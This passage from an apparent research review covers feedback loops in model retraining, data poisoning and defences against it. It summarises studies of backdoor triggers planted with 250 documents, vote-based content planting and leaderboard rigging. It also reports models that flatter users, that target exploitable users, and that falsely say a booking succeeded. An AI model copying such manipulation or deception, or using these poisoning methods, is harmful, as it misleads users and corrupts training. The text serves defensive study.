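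Developers also train models on the output of other models. For example, researchers fine-tuned the language model Alpaca on answers from another one. Zhang and colleagues analyse two models that each train on real data, raw synthetic data and human picks. Some of each model's synthetic data and picks come from the other model. They measure alignment as the average reward on a fixed set of test inputs.

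They then ask how including slightly more human picks in the first model's training data would affect both models' alignment in the long run. They call the effect on the first model self-influence and the effect on the other model cross-influence.

Both are effects on a stable state, so the two models first have to settle into one. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ bound how far retraining moves each model when the current pair of models changes by one unit. Each $g$ combines how much the training data shift, how strongly the slope of the training loss reacts to the data, and how sharply curved the loss is. Zhang and colleagues prove that the models converge to a single stable state under a condition that simplifies to

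$$3g_1+g_2<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_1+3g_2<1.$$

Real data don't depend on either model, so adding more reduces both numbers. For smooth models and bounded data, a large enough share of real data in both training sets is sufficient.

The smallest case in which honest curation backfires needs two numbers per model, one for accuracy and one for vividness. Suppose a text model writes captions, and users care only about accuracy. In each round, the text model copies both levels from the image model's latest output, and honest curation adds 1 to each. The image model learns from the captions, and each unit of vividness in them lowers the image model's accuracy by 2, while its vividness stays at 0.

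| Round | Caption accuracy | Caption vividness | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 and later | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Curation works for two rounds, but then its side effect feeds back through the image model and makes the captions less accurate than they would be without curation. If the image model had ignored the captions, their accuracy would have stayed at 1. This reversal can't happen when each model is described by a single number, because the direct effect of curation is then divided by $1-w$, where $w$ is the product of the two models' influences on each other. Since $1-w$ is positive whenever the loop settles, the effect keeps its sign.

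Zhang and colleagues give a different two-number example, but their models would never reach the stable state they calculate, because part of the distance from it grows 1.64-fold with each pass through both models. The caption example does settle, although it violates the convergence condition above. In linear systems of this kind that meet the condition, curation can backfire only if it pushes the model almost at right angles (more than 86 degrees) to what users care about. Backfiring therefore requires either strong coupling between the models or curation that was barely helping.

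The same researchers also simulated models with 24 numbers each. Curating the first model helped the second when the coupling was weak and harmed it when the coupling was strong, even though the push it passed on always pointed in a helpful direction.

In the image experiment, two generators trained on CIFAR-10 had opposite preferences, one for warm colours and one for cool. Each training set was half real images and half curated ones. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images, bringing the curated share to 60%. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when that share was larger.

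That is weaker evidence for backfiring than it sounds, because many of the extra "curated" images came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. Conflicting data can explain the result without the more surprising feedback in the caption example. When most of each model's synthetic data came from the other model (70% and 80%), neither satisfied its users, and the colours drifted back towards those of the real images.

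Corruption spreads in the same way. If saboteurs in the caption example push only for vividness, the image model still loses 2 units of accuracy, even though nobody attacked its own feedback. A simpler example, which doesn't depend on the linear model, is a generator that gets 20% of its training data from another site, where an attack has made every picture carry a logo. With exact training, at least 20% of the generator's pictures will carry a logo, even if its own annotators never pick a picture with one. The scraped pictures act as contaminated reference data, so a generator can be corrupted even when the corrupted share on its own platform is zero.

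The damage can also be hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, each using only data from the other model. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but its behaviour on the other model's kind of input clearly did. A developer who tests only on the usual inputs could therefore miss an attack introduced through another model's data.

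### Preferences that follow the model

Wei and colleagues let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. They describe each output by a list of features $f(x)$ of length 1 and users' taste by a list of weights $w$ of length at most 1. The reward is the match between the two, $r_w(x)=\langle w,f(x)\rangle$, and annotators pick an output with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r_w(x)}$. In each round, the model updates as before, except that annotators choose by their current taste. Users' taste then moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the average output of the new model $p_{t+1}$:

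$$w_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,w_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[f].$$

Without reference data, the model can settle on producing any single output. If it produces only cats and users have come to want only cats, neither the model nor the preferences change. Wei and colleagues prove that each such state attracts nearby ones, as long as no other output has identical features, but their proof covers only a small region. If the features don't overlap and choices are sharp, the proof requires the output to start with at least 87.5% of the probability.

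Honest users can therefore lose the output they originally preferred. Consider an example with two outputs that share no features, very large pools and $\tau=1$. Users initially prefer A to B by 0.2, but A makes up only 10% of the output. If tastes are fixed, A reaches a majority in round 11. If tastes move 1% of the way toward the output users see each round, A reaches a majority in round 15. If they move 10% of the way, A climbs to 13% by round three, but by then users have seen so much of B that they prefer it, and B takes over.

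Under a fixed reward, the loop recovers once attackers leave, at least in the exact mathematics, but it may not recover if users' tastes drift. Suppose A and B start out equally common, with the same preference of 0.2 for A and a 10% drift. For two rounds, half of all choices come from saboteurs who never pick A when they see B. When they leave, A's share has fallen to 15% and users' preference for it to 0.05. After one honest round the preference turns negative, and B goes on to win without the saboteurs.

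Drift can also make the loop more robust if the right output is established first. Suppose A dominates and the attackers always prefer B by 1. While users prefer A by only 0.2, B can spread if the attackers' share exceeds about 10%. Once users have fully adapted to A, that threshold rises to 27%. An attack is therefore most dangerous early, before users' preferences have settled.

### Choosing the reference data

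With enough reference data, retraining still converges to the same equilibrium from every starting point, but the condition that Wei and colleagues prove is very strict. At $\tau=1$ it requires more than 99.7% reference data, and at $\tau=5$, the value in their experiments, the curated share must be below one ten-billionth.

Most of this strictness comes from loose bounds. By the argument from the section on reference data, curation multiplies the distance between two models by at most $K$. A change of size $d$ in the taste $w$ shifts any annotator's choice probabilities by at most $\tau d/2$. Putting these two limits into the same proof gives a much weaker requirement,

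$$\alpha>1-\frac{1}{K+\tau},$$

which is 80% for pools of four and $\tau=1$, compared with 75% when tastes are fixed.

Wei and colleagues also propose a way to choose the reference data. The platform lists the classes of output it wants to preserve, sets a minimum share for each, and estimates what an example of each costs to collect. The exact problem is hard because the final equilibrium has no simple formula, so they replace it with a worst case in which the curated data contribute as little as possible to each class. In this worst case, a simple class with minimum share $\theta$ needs at least $\theta/\alpha$ of the reference data. For a fixed $\alpha$, finding the cheapest reference data is a linear program that standard software solves quickly, so the platform can try many values of $\alpha$.

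This design rule uses the floor from the earlier section. The floor holds whatever the annotators choose, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what share of them are hostile or how tastes change. It can't limit what attackers do with the rest of the output.

The CIFAR-10 test aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more each while users initially preferred airplanes. This requires at least 32% reference data, and the method used 33%, nearly all of it from those four classes. After 20 rounds, their shares were between 8.4% and 11.3%. Reference data spread evenly over all ten classes had a slightly lower cost at a 50% share, but left all four classes below 8%. At an 80% share, the even spread also met the minimums, but at about one and a half times the cost of the method's selection.

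As expected, in the runs without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% by round 20 when users initially wanted airplanes, and cats took over when they wanted cats. With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix. But in these runs users moved only 1% of the way towards the model each round, so 20 rounds could take them at most 18% of the way. The runs therefore mainly test nearly fixed tastes. In a separate run with 30% drift, the early signal was weaker and airplanes took over more slowly.

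Wei and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news texts about world affairs, sport, business and science. Without reference data, sport's share exceeded 90% by round ten if users initially preferred sport, and science similarly became dominant if they initially preferred science. Reference data again prevented this, though the shares fluctuated from round to round.

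### What counts as the optimum when tastes move

If users' tastes follow the model, the output they like best depends on when they are asked. One option is to measure alignment by their current taste. In the two-round attack, users end up giving B the highest possible reward, so the attacked model is perfectly aligned by that standard. The same is true of every resting point without reference data, so current taste is useless for detecting an attack.

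Judging by users' original taste leads to the opposite conclusion, since they preferred A. That standard works for sabotage, but it also counts every change of mind as a loss, even when people came to like something through ordinary experience.

A third option is to compare the attacked model with the one honest annotators would have produced from the same start. This seems the best fit for questions about corruption, because it allows tastes to change and counts only the change the attack caused. However, nobody observes the honest run. The comparison is at least well defined when there is enough reference data, because the honest loop then has one equilibrium. With too little, an honest run could also have ended at A or B, depending on which was more common at the start.

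### Imperfect training, finite samples and prompts

Most of these proofs assume that training reproduces the selected data exactly. In Wei and colleagues' airplane runs, exact training with very large pools would have raised the share of airplanes from 10% to 94% in one round. Even if the platform can select each candidate only once, keeping half of them can double a class's share each round, so four rounds would have been enough to reach 94%. A second type of image generator reached only 58–59% after ten rounds in all three repetitions. Its pictures also became blurrier, which made the classifier less sure what they showed.

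Imperfect training therefore slows an attack as much as it slows honest improvement, but it can also undo the protection from reference data. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output. In an earlier run, the model had reached only about three eighths of the predicted level, so they aimed for 40%. They made world news 44% of the reference data and reference data 90% of the training set. The model still produced only 14% world news, although exact training would have guaranteed at least 40%.

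Small errors matter much less. If each round of training misses its target by a total variation distance of at most $\delta$, and there is enough reference data, old errors shrink by the factor $\rho=K(1-\alpha)$ each round and the accumulated error never exceeds $\delta/(1-\rho)$. With pools of four and 83% reference data, this limit is about $3\delta$. Drawing 5,000 images from ten equally common classes causes an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, which can build up to about 5. GPT-2 missed its target by at least 26 points, which is large enough to make the bound nearly useless.

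Zhang and colleagues relax the assumption of exact training in a different way. Their models only have to minimise a training loss, not represent every distribution. But the proof requires that loss to have a single, well-curved minimum, which neural network losses don't have. The theory also leaves out sampling error, although in their 24-number simulation that error shrank quickly as the sample grew from 4 to 64.

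Other work replaces the annotator with an imperfect verifier, a program that accepts or rejects outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Beyond Model Collapse*, as showing that such selection can prevent collapse even when the generator is flawed. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* showed that the model still inherits the verifier's biases in the long run.

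A short calculation shows how both can be true. If a verifier accepts 80% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, the odds of a good output double every round, despite the verifier's mistakes. But suppose it accepts one kind of bad output 90% of the time. The ratio of that kind to good outputs grows by 12.5% each round, so if it starts out a hundredth as common, it overtakes them in round 40. The verifier's average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because such outputs are rare at first.

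The last idealisation is that there are no prompts. Zhang and colleagues include them, so their annotators compare outputs for the same prompt. If the model learns each prompt separately, the earlier thresholds apply to each prompt, and the corrupted share has to be measured for each prompt too. Saboteurs who make 1% of all choices on a platform are harmless if they spread those choices evenly, but if they concentrate them on a subject that accounts for 2% of all choices, they make half the choices on that subject.

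## Feedback from users of deployed models, and how to screen it

Chatbots usually show users one answer rather than asking them to pick the best of four. The user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but usually does neither. The theory can describe this kind of feedback, which gives small groups much more power.

Suppose a developer trains the next model on exactly the answers that got a thumbs-up. If $u(x)$ is the average probability that a user gives answer $x$ a thumbs-up, then

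$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[u]}.$$

This is the large-pool update with $u$ in place of $e^r$. Each answer has one fixed score, so the loop converges to the answers with the highest thumbs-up rate. When two groups have different tastes, the loop can converge to a mixture with large pools, but not with thumbs-up data.

Suppose ordinary users give answer A a thumbs-up 6% of the time and answer B 3% of the time, while saboteurs always approve of B and never of A. B takes over completely once saboteurs see more than 2.9% of the answers. If the same people instead had to pick one answer from a very large pool, with ordinary users preferring A by two to one, A would survive until saboteurs made half of the choices. The threshold is lower with thumbs-ups because ordinary users usually don't click, which adds nothing to the training set, whereas every forced pick adds one output.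 If A and B are equally common, saboteurs who see 2.9% of the answers supply a quarter of all thumbs-ups.

Developers of commercial chatbots combine user ratings with other signals instead of training on every answer with a thumbs-up. The model's answer also depends on the conversation. Both facts matter in the cases below.

### A bias that users share

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

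This explanation is partial, and OpenAI calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much the clicks contributed. The account covers a single update rather than a long retraining loop.

Still, the case fits the theory if $r$ is what users would endorse on reflection and $s$ is what makes them click right after reading an answer. The two usually agree, since a thumbs-down tends to mean something went wrong. But people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, and this biases many people's ratings in the same direction. The ratings follow $s$ almost entirely, even though nobody is attacking the model. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of $s$ more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between $s$ and $r$.

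Which answer training favours then depends heavily on the weights. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 higher than a flattering one, while the clicks score the flattering answer 1.5 higher. If the clicks have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by $1-2.5w$. It leads by 0.125 when the clicks have a weight of 35%, and trails by 0.125 when they have 45%. Enough training turns either small lead into a large difference in behaviour, so several changes that look harmless separately could together make the model favour flattering answers.

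OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. This was weak evidence because the test used measures like clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which probably share the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI then had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the user data looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user metrics are good.

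The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Asking users again a week later might bring $s$ closer to $r$, but fewer of them would answer.

### Two percent of users

A bias in user feedback can affect a model even when few users share it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when these exploitable users made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their urges while still giving the others appropriate advice.

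If the model had to treat all users alike, 2% would normally be too few to change its behaviour. In the earlier two-output example with a reward gap of 1, the preferred output could withstand a hostile share of 27%. But if something in the conversation reveals what kind of user is writing, a language model can learn a different answer for each kind. Each group then has its own retraining loop, with its own optimum and its own corrupted share.

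The clue doesn't have to identify exploitable users perfectly. Suppose these users account for 2% of conversations, and a certain way of writing appears in 80% of their conversations and 1% of everyone else's. They then account for 62% of the conversations with this clue and 0.4% of the rest. Corrupted feedback can therefore average 2% overall and still be the majority in the conversations where it does harm.

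This barely shows in an average over all users. If the harmful answers are worth 5 less to the 2% of users who get them, the overall average falls by only 0.1, and a slight improvement for the other 98% would cancel that. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Two percent can also be a lot of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users during its flattery problem, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 2% of that is 10 million.

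The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but did improve the safety scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The result need not contradict the guarantees for reference data, which are strong at such high shares but apply to each kind of conversation separately. If the safety data contain no conversations like the ones with exploitable users, the reference share for those conversations is close to zero, even if the overall share is high.

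The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped more, but it didn't stop harmful behaviour in a test where users wanted to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The model trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk them out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

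Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers accept that the feedback isn't typical of real people in every setting. The background texts included hints that the exploitable users were gullible, although the result held without them. Harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training can lead a model to find and exploit a minority of exploitable users if one exists, but they don't show how large that minority is among real users.

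Paid annotators are harder for a model to manipulate than users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators lose this protection if they write the conversations they rate.

### A few hundred votes or documents

An attacker can also create a rare group of inputs on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, can plant false content that other users will see. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on such votes mixed with ordinary feedback.

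With 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them from the attacker, the model endorsed an invented animal on 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The attacker's share of the data mattered less than the number of the attacker's examples. A hundred of these still produced a rate of 73% when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

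The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually gave the same answer as before training, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were planted, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with the original 10% share of planted examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. The attack also worked less well with DPO than with the method used in the main tests, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

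The largest experiment on this question used poisoned documents rather than votes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

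A set of 250 poisoned documents was enough for every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. The models behaved normally without the trigger.

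The idealised theory explains part of this. If a model learns each kind of prompt separately, the corrupted share for the trigger phrase is 100%, because the attacker wrote every training example that contains it. A single document would then be enough, but real training needs more. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of separate learning steps on the planted examples.

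This is consistent with the finding of Yang and colleagues that an attacker normally has to reverse more labels in a larger dataset. Reversed labels have to outweigh clean ones, but clean examples have little influence on how the model treats a phrase that none of them contains.

A condition on the average reward therefore can't rule out such an attack. If one prompt in 100,000 is affected and the reward on those prompts falls by 10, the average over all prompts falls by 0.0001. The covariance condition is also an average, so it can miss the attack too. Robust training losses may not help either, if no other labels contradict the planted ones.

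Two caveats apply to the 250-document result. An attacker who can write training documents has more freedom than one who can only vote on what a model says. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

### Limits on accounts

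The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can give. This lowers $\varphi$ when malicious users are unusually active. In the earlier example, where malicious users were ten times as active as everyone else, ignoring all their extra ratings would cut $\varphi$ from 34% to 5%.

Public leaderboards provide some evidence of how much effort it takes to manipulate user feedback. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that an attacker could move the second-ranked model to first place with about 700 votes. This would take about 45,000 prompts, because the target model appears in few of the comparisons. With a limit of 50 prompts a day, the attacker would need 30 accounts for a month. The site already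 had rate limits and protection against bots, and added a login and further checks after the researchers reported the problem. At the time, its developers knew of no real attempt at manipulation.

The same limit would do little to stop planted content. In two days, a single account could cast a hundred votes on a topic nobody else discusses. A stricter limit would help, but it would also discard some feedback from honest heavy users, who may know the product's faults best. An attacker can also open more accounts unless registration is expensive or requires proof of identity, and either measure would deter some honest users too.

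### Questions with known answers

A developer can mix in comparisons where the better answer is obvious and exclude people who get too many wrong. This works well against people who click at random. It also limits the harm that the remaining hostile annotators can do, because they have to answer honestly wherever they suspect a check.

Honest annotators make mistakes, so the rule should allow some misses. Suppose each annotator gets ten checks, honest annotators miss 5% of them, and the rule excludes anyone who misses three or more. It would exclude about 1% of honest annotators and practically everyone who always lies. Someone who lies on a fifth of all comparisons would have a 41% chance of exclusion. A saboteur who lies only about one particular output would pass as often as an honest annotator, unless the checks include that output.

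The checks also can't cover matters of taste, which have no right answer. There is little evidence on how useful they are for preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who pass attention checks still contradict themselves. They suggest repeating a small number of items instead, which needs no agreed answer. But a strict rule against inconsistency would exclude many people. In their data on harmful prompts, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to 37% of similar pairs. Whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models is an open question.

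Neither check suits thumbs-up data very well, because users write their own prompts and most rate only a few answers.

### Agreement and outliers

Another option is to give more weight to annotators who agree with others. This lowers the effective $\varphi$, but only if most annotators are honest. Suppose 20% of annotators have exactly reversed preferences, and everyone's weight is proportional to how often they agree with a randomly chosen annotator. The hostile group's influence then falls from 20% to 16% on pairs with a reward gap of 1, and to 8% on clear-cut pairs with a gap of 3. If 60% of annotators are hostile, their influence at a gap of 1 rises to 62%.

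The effect at a gap of 1 is modest because honest people often disagree on close calls. Sharper weights would have a larger effect, but it could go in either direction. They would also reduce the influence of sincere minorities.

Removing outliers altogether is the extreme version. It lowers $\varphi$ if hostile annotators stand out, and otherwise limits which $s$ they can choose. Suppose an optimum already dominates, 20% of choices are hostile, and the screen keeps $s$ within 0.5 of the genuine reward for every output. With very large pools, a rival can then spread only if its genuine reward is at most 0.3 below the optimum's. Without the screen, the hostile group could spread far worse outputs.

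Wei and Zhang warn that this kind of screening can also discard the genuine preferences of minority groups and so bias the model. A screen for unusual taste, for example, might remove many of the 28% of raters in Higashi's artwork data who went against the population's main preference. Such a screen may also miss a careful attacker. In the attack that Wei and Zhang designed, the penalty for standing out is an average over the model's current outputs, so a large difference on a rare output adds almost nothing to the penalty. A screen that uses the same kind of average would miss that difference.

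*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tests several screens in simulations:

- Suspending people who repeat the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy. An attacker can avoid this by varying the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voters caught some of the cleverer strategies. When the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal, the detection rate for one of them dropped to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain.
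- Discarding individual votes that contradict the existing ranking works even if the attacker has many accounts. At the strictest setting, the two best strategies still raised the target model by six and seven places, compared with ten and nine at the loosest.

The last screen can discard honest votes. At the strictest setting, it discards a vote if the losing side had more than a 70% chance of winning according to the ranking. With a reward gap of 1, honest annotators pick the less popular output 27% of the time, and the screen would discard all of those picks. The remaining votes would be unanimous, so a reward model trained on them would greatly overestimate the gap. If the existing ranking is wrong, the screen also discards the honest votes that could correct it.

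### Who judges what

Screening annotators doesn't stop whoever assigns the work from influencing the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that choosing who judges which item can steer a model even if every judgement is honest. They used each person's past judgements to predict who would score which items high or low, and assigned the work accordingly. Everyone still judged the same number of items, and every item got the same number of judgements.

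In one test on the safety of chatbot answers, this added 63 percentage points to the share of new answers that the model marked unsafe. Three other tests gave increases of 5 to 9 points, one of which could have been due to chance. On videos of road hazards, the researchers could move the average predicted score about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale.

In the theory's terms, the organiser chooses $s$ by choosing which honest people supply it, and $\varphi$ has no clear meaning because nobody lies. Liu and colleagues reduced this freedom by making some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past judgements. On the road videos, this brought the upward-steered and downward-steered models closer together without reducing anyone's participation, but it leaves the organiser less room to match people to items by expertise or availability. Such a rule should also make it harder for outside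 saboteurs to pick their targets, though users of an open chatbot decide what to ask.

### Making honest reports worthwhile

The remaining approach is to change what people gain by lying. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that existing methods are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single person can make the final model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

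With $k$ annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem from voting theory that, roughly, a strategyproof rule either always follows one person or only chooses between two fixed options. Following one person can leave the other $k-1$ dissatisfied, and the two fixed options may be ones that nobody likes.

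As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward to each annotator, take the median for each feature, and allow for estimation error. Suppose five people want the weight on politeness to be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the last person claims to want 100, the mean rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. If the first person claims to want 100 instead, the median rises, but only to 4, which is further from the 1 that person wants.

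As long as hostile annotators are a minority, the median limits their freedom to choose $s$ by keeping each weight within the range of the honest annotators' weights. Under the paper's assumptions, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons per person. These assumptions are strong. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, the model must be able to adjust each feature independently, and every annotator's comparisons must cover all the features well.

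The method also needs a lot of data from each person. The part of the error bound that comes from estimating the rewards is proportional to $k/\sqrt n$, so with ten times as many annotators, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. A small paid panel may be able to provide this much data, but millions of users who each click a few times can't. A median also gives little weight to a minority's strong preferences, even when they are sincere.

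Some researchers have designed payments that reward honest reports, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. A rival platform could pay its saboteurs more. Strategyproof methods also assume that people lie to get a model they like better. A saboteur who wants a bad model can report that preference truthfully, and the method will count it like anyone else's.
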